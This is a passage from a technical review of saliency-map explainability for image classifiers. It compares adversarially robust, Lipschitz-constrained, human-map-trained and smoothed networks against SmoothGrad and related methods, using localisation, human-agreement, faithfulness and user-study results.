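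Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, which makes both tests easier to pass than they look. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, cite an earlier finding that a central Gaussian blob, which doesn't depend on the network, passes the IoU test on about 52 per cent of ImageNet photographs. They therefore left out photographs with more than one box or with a box covering over half the picture. This makes the test harder for the blob to pass, but small objects are often in the middle too.

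Both tests also assume that the network recognises an image by its main object. They would give a low score to an accurate map of the classifier that recognised cars by the highway, even though a highway is real evidence of a car. A higher score after robust training may therefore mean that the map became more accurate or that the network stopped using the background.

### Robust and ordinary networks on ImageNet

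Nourelahi and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures. For each pair, they used 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly. The table shows the results for the plain gradient, with the ordinary network first in each cell.

| Architecture | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pointing game (%) | IoU above 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 / 39.8 | 76.5 / 79.9 | 43.0 / 46.3 |
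| GoogLeNet | 69.8 / 50.9 | 76.4 / 85.8 | 48.3 / 52.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9 / 50.4 | 79.1 / 83.3 | 47.3 / 50.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 / 56.3 | 64.5 / 86.2 | 36.5 / 54.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 / 66.1 | 66.2 / 86.0 | 36.0 / 56.1 |

The robust network did better in every pair, although the gain was only 3 or 4 points for AlexNet and MobileNet. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, whose ordinary versions had the worst maps, gained the most. All five robust networks were much less accurate than their ordinary versions. The results for integrated gradients were less consistent. The share of maps passing the IoU test fell from 43.9 to 36.7 per cent for AlexNet but rose from 40.6 to 51.4 per cent for ResNet-50.

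Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 seem to respond mainly to the object rather than the background. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the object's box in 91.95 per cent of the photographs for both versions. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, gave 93.2 per cent for the ordinary version and 92.1 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore mostly changed how well the plain gradient shows the object. Grain in the ordinary version's gradient is a likely reason, since one stray bright pixel decides the pointing game and a few can distort the box drawn from the map.

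The IoU results are harder to interpret. They improved for all five architectures with RISE, by 4 to 18 points, but fell for all five with two other image-altering methods. Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference for the image-altering methods as a group, or for Grad-CAM and its relatives. An engineer who only wants to find the object would do better with Grad-CAM on the ordinary ResNet-50, which passed the IoU test 66.1 per cent of the time, than with the plain gradient on the robust one.

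Better gradient maps may not require such a large loss of accuracy. Nourelahi and colleagues also tested AdvProp, which trains a network on both ordinary and altered images. The ResNet-50 trained this way with a one-step attack was 77.3 per cent accurate, slightly better than the ordinary version. Its plain gradient scored 75.6 per cent on the pointing game and passed the IoU test 48.9 per cent of the time. It got about half of the robust network's gain on the first test and 70 per cent on the second. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only one network.

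Nourelahi and colleagues also tried deletion scores, which add up the network's confidence as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so a lower total is better. The robust networks always scored better, but they were also much less confident to begin with. If one network's confidence falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0 and another's falls from 0.5 to 0, the totals are 0.45 and 0.25, even though the two maps are equally good. Across the networks, the average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average confidence. The ordinary networks scored better on insertion, the reverse test, in which pixels reappear and a higher total is better. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks that differ in confidence.

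*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) also measured IoU for ordinary and robust networks. The gradient maps of robust networks scored higher on tasks that required simple reasoning. Every method did worse on tasks that required more complex reasoning, for both kinds of network. Good localisation of a single object may therefore be weak evidence about maps of more complicated decisions.

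### The parts that people click

A bounding box gives equal weight to a dog's face and the grass between its legs. Two online games, ClickMe and Clicktionary, give more detailed maps. One player uncovers the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for naming the object, and a partner tries to name it as quickly as possible. The human map records how likely players were to select each pixel. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs and Clicktionary only 200, but Clicktionary's maps are more reliable.

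Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with the gradient maps of 84 networks. They ranked the pixels in each map and calculated Spearman's correlation, which for n pixels without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel i. If people rank four pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and the network's map ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. People do not agree perfectly either. When Fel and colleagues split the players into random halves, the two halves' maps had an average correlation of 0.66. They divided each network's correlation by this number:

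human agreement = average ρ / 0.66

A score of 100 per cent therefore means that the network agrees with people as closely as one half of the players agrees with the other half.

No network agreed closely with people. The best, DenseNet121, scored 38 per cent, a correlation of about 0.25. The 84 networks included 13 trained to resist noise or attacks, so this kind of training was not enough to produce close agreement. People mostly chose the faces of animals and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks used more of the context. Among the most accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent, scored only 22 per cent for agreement, the same as a network with 63 per cent accuracy. Fel and colleagues suggest that the newer networks may rely on shortcuts in ImageNet or may have become better than people at the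 task.

The tendency to put objects in the middle of photographs also affects these results. Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and used it for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this fixed map.

The measure probably also gives grainy maps lower scores. Suppose a saliency map is the human map plus random noise of the same variance. Its ordinary correlation with the human map is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts the variance of the noise by a factor of nine. If the human map changes little over that distance, the correlation rises to about 0.95, although the averaging adds no information about the network. A smoother network could gain in the same way without using different parts of the image. Blurring the ordinary networks' maps by the same amount before comparing them would show how much this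 matters.

In ClickMe, the player's partner is VGG16, a convolutional network, whereas in Clicktionary it is another person. ClickMe players may have learned which parts of an image helped VGG16, and their maps might partly reflect that. But Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and agreement whichever set of maps they used, so VGG16's role in the game probably doesn't explain their main result.

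### Networks that cannot be steep

The highest reported agreement with ClickMe comes from networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is

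average of f(x) over class −1 − average of f(x) over class 1 + λ × average of max(0, m − y f(x))

The first two terms reward a large gap between the outputs for the two classes. An ordinary network could widen this gap without limit by scaling up its output, but here the outputs for two images can't differ by more than the distance between the images. The largest possible gap therefore equals the average distance between paired images when the two classes are paired to make that average as small as possible. The last term penalises images that are on the wrong side of the decision boundary or whose output is within m of it.

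For example, suppose that each image has one pixel, which is 3 for one class and −1 for the other. The function f(x) = x − 1 outputs 2 for the first class and −2 for the second. These outputs differ by 4, which is also the distance between the classes. The first class's output, 2, is also its distance from the boundary at x = 1. Serrurier and colleagues proved that something similar holds for images if the classes are well separated and the network minimises the loss exactly. The gradient at an image then points toward both the nearest point on the boundary, which is |f(x)| away, and the image's partner in the other class.

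This gives the saliency map a clear meaning, since it shows how to change an image into its partner. But the pairing depends on distances between pixel values, so a cat's partner may be a dog with a different pose and background. Images between the two would be blends of the photographs rather than realistic animals. Serrurier and colleagues found that following the gradient gave convincing changes for clothing and faces but less clear ones for ImageNet. They suggest that a pairing may be hard to define for every two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

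Serrurier and colleagues report that, on the ClickMe images, their ResNet-50 agreed with people more than any of over 100 other networks. These included a ResNet-50 that Fel and colleagues had trained on the human maps. This is impressive because Serrurier and colleagues' network never saw a human map. But they changed the layers, the activation function and the loss together, so we don't know whether the limited slope or the optimal-transport loss was responsible. They infer that their networks rely less on misleading correlations. That may be true, but the agreement could also be closer because their saliency maps are less grainy.

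They also measured faithfulness more directly, by adding up the attributions in random sets of pixels and correlating the totals with how far the score drops when those pixels are set to zero. For plain gradients on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.147, compared with 0.049 for an ordinary ResNet-50. With random values instead of zeros, it was 0.240 compared with 0.004. These are clear improvements, but the map still accounts for little of the variation in the score.

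The maps also changed less when the image changed slightly. On ImageNet, the average rank correlation between the maps of nearby images was 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary network. But a small change to the image still altered the map considerably, even with a strict limit on slope.

The optimal-transport ResNet-50 was 67 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 75 per cent for the ordinary one. A version with twice as many parameters reached 70 per cent. Training took three to six times as long.

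### Training on human maps

Fel and colleagues took a more direct approach, which they call the neural harmonizer. They added a penalty for disagreement between the gradient map M and the human map H to the classification loss:

λ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(M))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(H))⁺‖

Here Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, z rescales it to mean zero and standard deviation one, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. The penalty therefore compares the most important regions at several levels of detail. Because z removes the gradient's overall size, a network cannot reduce the penalty just by shrinking its gradients.

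A vision transformer's agreement with ClickMe rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent on images outside the training set, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but little accuracy. A network can therefore learn human-like maps without losing accuracy and without a penalty on the size of its gradient. But the high agreement is less surprising than in Serrurier and colleagues' experiment, because these networks were trained to agree with ClickMe.

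Fel and colleagues also tested whether the network's decisions became more human-like. They showed 199 people photographs in which between 1 and 100 per cent of the most important pixels were visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each one contained an animal. The networks did the same task without a time limit. After harmonization, the vision transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, although its training had not included this task. This is good evidence that training on human maps changed the network's behaviour and not only its gradient. Repeating the experiment with optimal-transport networks would show whether their agreement with people extends to their decisions.

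### A smoothing block inside a robust network

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps A, each of which records where some pattern occurs. Their smoothing block blurs each feature map with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter G, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights W, and adds the result to the original:

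new A = A + W(G(A))

They motivate the block with a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)w. When the image changes from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

so a less sharply curved function H gives a steadier gradient. However, the gradient of this model is always a multiple of w. After taking absolute values and rescaling, its saliency map is the same for every image, whatever the curvature. The formula limits how much the map's brightness changes, but it can't explain why the pattern in a deep network's map would become steadier.

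Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-pixel budget, and adversarial training with the smoothing block after the first stage of the network. The table gives the results for plain gradients. Lower output instability and higher ROAD scores are better.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Under attack (%) | Gini index | Output instability | ROAD score |
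|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
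| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, with smoothing | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two sets of small images, and networks with the smoothing block kept nearly all of this gain. On Imagenette, sparsity hardly changed. Adversarial training also made the maps more stable under random noise that didn't change the network's prediction. Maps from ordinary networks were the least stable and those from networks with the smoothing block were the most stable, especially on Imagenette.

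Output instability gives a different picture. It compares the change in the map, φ, with the change in the class scores, S, and takes the largest ratio over nearby images x′ with the same prediction:

‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖

A small constant keeps the denominator above zero. Leaving aside a median-filter variant, ordinary training had the best value for plain gradients on all three datasets. It was also best for integrated gradients, with one possible exception on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network's value was 4.25 and the study gives the smoothed network's as 4.36 in one place and 4.16 in another. The smoothing block therefore mostly repaired part of the damage from adversarial training, and it made almost no difference to plain gradients on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter beat ordinary training in four of the six comparisons, but made integrated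 gradients on Fashion-MNIST much less stable.

Bhusal and colleagues interpret the higher instability after adversarial training to mean that the maps fluctuate even when the output barely changes. Part of the increase may come from the formula. If two networks' maps change equally but the robust network's class scores change half as much, its instability is twice as high. The formula also divides the change at each pixel by the pixel's original value, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2. This puts sparse maps at a disadvantage because most of their values are close to zero.

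The ROAD scores suggest that the maps remained about as faithful as before. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette. Smoothing then left the CIFAR-10 score unchanged and lowered the Imagenette score to 0.38. The clearest gain from smoothing was for plain gradients on Imagenette, but it may not mean that the maps are more faithful, because Song and colleagues found that blurring alone usually improves a map's ROAD score.

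Accuracy on Imagenette fell surprisingly far, from 96.3 to 66.6 per cent, for a budget of only 1/255 per pixel. Gong and colleagues lost no accuracy on the same dataset with a budget about two and a half times as large. Bhusal and colleagues' attack took steps of 2/255, twice the whole budget, which may have made the training less effective. Whatever the cause, their Imagenette results are weak evidence of how a well-trained robust network would perform.

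### Ratings of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps. Each student saw 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a map from each of the three networks, in random order and without knowing which network produced each map. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. At the end, they compared the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

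| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58 |

People clearly preferred the maps from robust networks. The smoothing block raised sufficiency ratings by another third of a point but trust ratings by only 0.06. Bhusal and colleagues report extremely small p-values for all the differences. Their analysis seems to treat each student's many ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, but the preference for robust networks is too large for this to matter much.

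It is less clear that the students understood the networks better. They could not check what a network had used, so they had to judge whether its map looked like a reasonable explanation. Their comments support this, describing the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete. One comment praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better.

The trust ratings are more worrying because they rose by more than a point for networks that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, for example, the error rate was 9.1 per cent after ordinary training and 19.2 per cent after adversarial training with smoothing. The robust networks did deserve more trust under attack, but nobody asked the students about attacks. A clean map could therefore lead people to place more trust in a less accurate classifier.

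### Predicting what the network will do

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people predict the network's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict what the network will do after a change to the input. In experiments, the explanation method LIME helped people with both tasks on tables of data, but no method definitely helped with both on text.

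Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested forward simulation for image classifiers with 1,150 people. Participants studied images together with the network's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for new images without seeing any maps, so a map could help only by teaching them something general about the network. For each method, Colin and colleagues calculated

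utility = accuracy of people who had seen the maps / accuracy of people who had not

after 5, 10 and 15 training images, and combined the results. A utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. One control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the network.

The first task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background. The second used a network that distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The third used an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

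| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The maps helped in the first two tasks but not with the foxes. Comparing SmoothGrad with the plain gradient is the closest test of whether a cleaner map helps, because both maps come from the same network. SmoothGrad did better on huskies and wolves, no better on leaves, and slightly worse on foxes, where neither map had a significant effect. So cleaner maps can help people understand a network, but we can't assume they will.

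Colin and colleagues also found that the maps with the best deletion scores were not the most useful, and that the relationship between score and usefulness may even have been slightly negative. They think the maps failed with the foxes because a map shows which parts of an image affect the network's answer, but not which features of those parts matter. Both kinds of fox have ears, so a bright patch on the ears doesn't show which ear shape leads to which answer. In their data, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Training for smoother gradients could make the patch on the ears much clearer without solving this problem. Following a robust network's gradient for many steps might help more, because the altered image could show how the ears would have to change for the network to give the other answer.

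*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes two studies in which explanations had little benefit. In one, visual explanations did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images. In the other, saliency maps had no effect on people's trust in a model that estimates age. These results differ from the students' ratings, perhaps because the students were comparing maps of very different quality and had no other information to go on.

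None of these prediction experiments compared networks with different training. Ross and Doshi-Velez's 11-person pilot did, but it asked people about altered digits rather than saliency maps. A suitable experiment would repeat Colin and colleagues' procedure with an ordinary network, a robust one and perhaps one trained on human maps. Each network would need its own group of people who saw no maps, because robust training might make a network easier to predict even without them. For example, if maps raised people's accuracy from 60 to 66 per cent for the ordinary network and from 70 to 77 per cent for the robust one, the utility would be 1.1 for both, so the robust network's maps would be no more helpful even though people predicted that network more accurately.

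Counterfactual simulation would suit gradient maps even better, since a derivative describes how the network's score changes when a pixel changes. People would see a map and a proposed change to the image, then predict whether the score would rise or fall. They would need the signs of the derivatives, which most saliency maps remove by taking absolute values.

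## Other routes to cleaner maps and what smoother training adds

Smoother training often lowers accuracy and can multiply the training time, so it is worth using only if it has an advantage over methods applied after training. Averaging a finished network's gradients gives a clean map, and so does smoothing its activation functions. Neither method changes the network that makes the decisions, so the clean map describes a slightly different function. Smoother training removes this mismatch by changing the network itself, but that causes a different problem.

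### The function that SmoothGrad explains

With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad's map is the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at x is the original model's average output around x:

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

Moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε)

This also holds for ReLU networks, because a random copy almost never lands exactly on a kink.

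Take the rippled function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) again, whose slope swings by 10 on either side of 1. Blurring multiplies a ripple of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.03 and ω = 100, this factor is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, so the slope becomes

1 + 0.11 cos(100x)

Averaging over unlimited copies would shrink the swing from 10 to about 0.11. With 50 copies, the result would typically be off by about 1, which is as large as the steady slope. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies.

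The model itself is as sensitive as before. At x = 0, its real slope is 11 and the blurred slope is 1.11. The table compares what each slope predicts with what the model does.

| Change in x, starting from 0 | Actual change in f | Predicted by the plain slope | Predicted by the blurred slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 11 | 1.11 |

The first row shows the kind of fault that Ross and Doshi-Velez feared SmoothGrad would hide. If x is a background pixel, a tiny change to it moves the score about eight times as much as you would expect from the clean map.

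The second row supports the opposite view. People who ask which pixels matter are rarely asking about changes of one hundredth, and for a large change the blurred slope is much closer to the truth. More precisely, suppose that we want one list of weights a that best predicts the effect of random changes ε, by minimising the average of

(f(x + ε) − f(x) − a·ε)²

For normally distributed changes, the best a is exactly the average of ∇f(x + ε), which is SmoothGrad's expected output. *On the infidelity and sensitivity of explanations* derives a related result for more general changes, where the best explanation loosely combines SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. So an explanation can describe a model's behaviour over a neighbourhood, and SmoothGrad does this as well as any linear map can.

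Even the best linear map may still describe the model poorly. In the example, random input changes with a standard deviation of 0.03 change the output by a root mean square of about 0.078. The blurred slope predicts these changes with an error of 0.071, only slightly better than predicting no change. The plain slope does far worse, with an error of 0.31. At this scale most of the model's behaviour is ripple, which no single slope can describe. A SmoothGrad map would be less misleading if it came with a measure of how much the gradients varied between the copies.

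### Replacing the activation functions after training

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a faster way to smooth the map. They keep the trained weights but replace each ReLU with softplus when computing the map. Softplus is Srinivas and colleagues' rounded ReLU without the division by 2, and β again sets how sharply it bends.

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. With β = 1, the slope of softplus is 0.475 at x = −0.1 and 0.525 at x = 0.1, so a small change to the image can no longer switch a neuron's contribution on or off.

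They wanted to protect saliency maps from manipulation. To turn the map M of an image x into a chosen picture T, they searched for a nearby image x′ that minimised

‖M(x′) − T‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The second term keeps the network's output the same. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the method closely reproduced the target maps for all six explanation methods tested, without changing any classification.

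Their explanation is geometric. The images that give the same output as x form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way and leaves the output alone. For a softplus network, they proved that the direction of the gradient changes by at most

β × C × d

where d is the distance travelled along the surface and C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore gives a stronger guarantee, although C can be very large in a deep network. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite β, so the theorem gives it no guarantee.

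In the experiments, lowering β on a manipulated image restored the original map, as did increasing the noise in SmoothGrad. Attacks aimed directly at either kind of smoothed map were less successful. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with one layer, the softplus gradient exactly equals the average of the ReLU gradients over a bell-shaped distribution of noise. In deeper networks the two methods' maps only look similar, but softplus needs a single forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

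A map that resists manipulation is useful but not necessarily faithful. The manipulated image has a different gradient, so the plain map is correct there, and the smoothed map doesn't show the change. The softplus network is also a function that nobody trained. Its nonzero output at zero, which the division by 2 would remove, can build up over many layers. In their attack on DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start from β = 30 because at lower values the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU one. Training the network with softplus from the start avoids this problem, since the weights then suit the function whose gradient the map shows.

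### Simplicity and faithfulness

Blurring a finished model's map makes it simpler but somewhat less accurate about the model's gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues define this loss of accuracy, which they call the explanation gap, as the squared difference between the original and blurred gradients, summed over the images. In the rippled example, noise of 0.01 leaves a swing of 6.1 and an average squared difference of 7.7. Noise of 0.03 removes nearly all the swing but raises the average squared difference to 49.

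Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that such a trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They also proved that an explanation's stability depends on the model's stability, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free", meaning without loss of faithfulness. Blurring a less robust model makes its explanations more stable but can make them less faithful. They report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network. Making a model robust usually has other drawbacks, however, and the maps can still change noticeably, as they did for Serrurier and colleagues' networks.

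Whether blurring makes a map less faithful also depends on how faithfulness is defined. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) separates measures that compare an explanation with the gradient from measures that test how well it predicts the model's output for nearby inputs. The plain gradient scores perfectly on the first kind, so any smoothing lowers the score, but SmoothGrad can score higher than the gradient on the second, as it did for the larger change in the table. Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to the first kind when it uses Euclidean distance and the changes are normally distributed. Their result is therefore a good reason not to treat a SmoothGrad map as the model's gradient, but a weaker reason to reject it as a summary of the model's behaviour.

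Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the trade-off on Imagenette. They used expected frequency to measure grain. This is the map's average spatial frequency, weighted by the map's power at each frequency. The full gap is hard to calculate for most explanation methods, so they used the change in expected frequency instead. The table compares small convolutional networks trained with ReLU and with softplus (β = 0.9). Values are multiplied by 10,000, and lower is better.

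| Map | ReLU network: grain | ReLU network: gap | Softplus network: grain | Softplus network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network was less grainy than any map of the ReLU network, including its SmoothGrad map. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network changed almost nothing, because its gradient had little fine grain to remove. This is the most direct evidence that training can reduce grain more than averaging can.

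The zero gaps mean less than they seem to, because the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. The substitute measure is also so crude that a map highlighting the cat instead of the dog beside it would have a gap close to zero if its detail were equally fine. The networks were weak as well. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at 60 per cent validation accuracy to make the comparison fair, since ReLU networks learn faster. When they let training continue until progress stopped, the smoother networks were less accurate and the difference in grain was less clear.

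Batch normalisation also increased the grain considerably, while adding random noise to the training images had a negligible effect. Vision transformers did not follow the pattern. Of two trained on Imagenette, the one with ReLU scored 0.239 and the one with the smoother GELU function scored slightly worse, at 0.248. SmoothGrad did not reduce the grain of either. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did change a transformer's maps with gradient regularisation, so smoother training may still help transformers, but changing the activation function alone does not seem to.

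### Clean maps as training targets

Averaging and robust training can also be compared by how useful their maps are for training new networks. Noack and colleagues took target maps from either an ordinary or an adversarially trained network, using either the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, and set the weakest values in each map to zero. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of new networks trained with these targets, under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

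| Source of the targets | Plain gradient (%) | SmoothGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 16.7 | 28.0 |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.9 | 46.6 |

The plain gradient of the robust network was a much better target than the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary one. Even the cleaned maps of the ordinary network did worse than Jacobian regularisation, which uses no target and gave 32.3 per cent. The order was the same on MNIST. The comparison somewhat favours the robust network's plain gradient, because Noack and colleagues tuned the strength of the training penalties for that target and reused the values for the others. But the 12-point difference is large and suggests that robust training changes what the gradient contains as well as how grainy it looks.

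SmoothGrad also helped less when the source network was more robust. It raised the new network's robustness by 11 points when the targets came from the ordinary network and by 7 when they came from the robust network in the table. For a second robust network, trained with a Euclidean budget four times as large, it added only 1 point, from 47.2 to 48.2 per cent. This fits Mehrpanah and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad barely changed the softplus network's maps. However, these figures don't measure how readable or faithful the new networks' maps were.

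### Saliency guided training

It is possible to train for cleaner maps without an attack, a gradient penalty or a target. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, compute the gradient map of each training image and replace the lowest-ranked half of the values with random ones. The loss is then

L(x, y) + λ D(P(x) ‖ P(x̃))

where x̃ is the altered image and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities for both images. For example, if the probabilities for two classes change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), D is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The network can lower this penalty by ignoring the pixels that its own gradient ranks as unimportant, which should push their derivatives towards zero.

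Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.4 to 99.3 per cent on MNIST, from 92.0 to 91.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6 to 96.9 on photographs of birds. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 155 minutes instead of 47. The maps were sparser, and Ismail and colleagues thought they showed the object more clearly.

To test faithfulness, Ismail and colleagues blacked out the highest-ranked pixels of MNIST digits and summed the network's accuracy as they removed more pixels. The total for plain gradients fell from 3,360 after ordinary training to 1,818 after guided training, so accuracy dropped much faster. Fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network with the new loss gave 2,259. They restricted the test to MNIST because black is a natural background there. But a half-erased digit is still unlike anything in the training set, and a network that relies on fewer pixels will fail sooner when it loses them. The faster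 drop may therefore reflect a more fragile network as well as a better map.

The method could also reinforce an early mistake. The gradient can be close to zero at a pixel that matters, for example where the function has levelled off. If the network gives such a pixel a low rank, the loss pushes the network to stop using it. The final map would then be accurate, but the network would have discarded useful evidence because of a flaw in the original map.

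Ismail and colleagues' experiments on text and artificial time series allow a direct comparison with SmoothGrad. For text, the table shows comprehensiveness, which is how far the network's confidence falls when the highest-ranked words are removed. For time series, the informative values are known, and the table shows how much more precisely the map identified them than a random ranking did. Higher is better in both cases.

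| Data and network | Ordinary training, plain gradient | Ordinary training, SmoothGrad | Guided training, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.240 |
| Pairs of sentences, recurrent network | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.126 |
| Time series, convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.168 |
| Time series, transformer | −0.054 | −0.018 | −0.062 |

In the first three rows, guided training improved the plain gradient but SmoothGrad did not. With the transformer, only SmoothGrad helped, and only a little, though every map was still less precise than a random ranking. The artificial time series are the best evidence because we know which of their values are informative. None of these experiments used photographs, which SmoothGrad was designed for.

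The evidence for images is mixed. McClure and colleagues found that the maps of an adversarially trained network matched the informative brain regions better than SmoothGrad did. But in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test on ImageNet, averaging the squared gradients of an ordinary network greatly improved the results. Some of that improvement may arise because the test gives blurry maps higher scores, but averaging could also provide much of the benefit of robust training for finding informative pixels. A fair comparison would apply SmoothGrad and the squared version to ordinary and robust networks on the same photographs, and blur all the maps equally before scoring them.

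### When it matters that the model has changed

SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the model, and smoother training has a similar weakness if the question is about an existing model. It produces a second model, whose map does not explain the first even if their predictions are similar. The classifiers with weights (1, 5) and (1, 0) make the same prediction on every image in which the second pixel is black, but only the first is sensitive to that pixel. An engineer who replaced the first with the second to get a cleaner map would conclude that the pixel has no effect.

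The two models often classify photographs differently. In Noack and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 95 per cent accurate and their more robust one 76 per cent, so they must have disagreed on at least 19 per cent of the test images. For those images, the robust network's map explains a different decision. Training an existing network a little further, as Ismail and colleagues did, probably keeps the two models more similar, but the new map still explains the new model's decisions rather than the original's.

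This matters most when someone audits a model that is already in use. Suppose a hospital's network has misdiagnosed a patient, and investigators want to know whether it was responding to hairs on the skin. A robust network trained on the same photographs may ignore hairs, so its clean map could lead them to conclude wrongly that the hospital's network ignores them too. They need to examine the original network, even if its plain gradient is hard to read. They could use SmoothGrad, keeping in mind that it averages gradients over a neighbourhood of the input.

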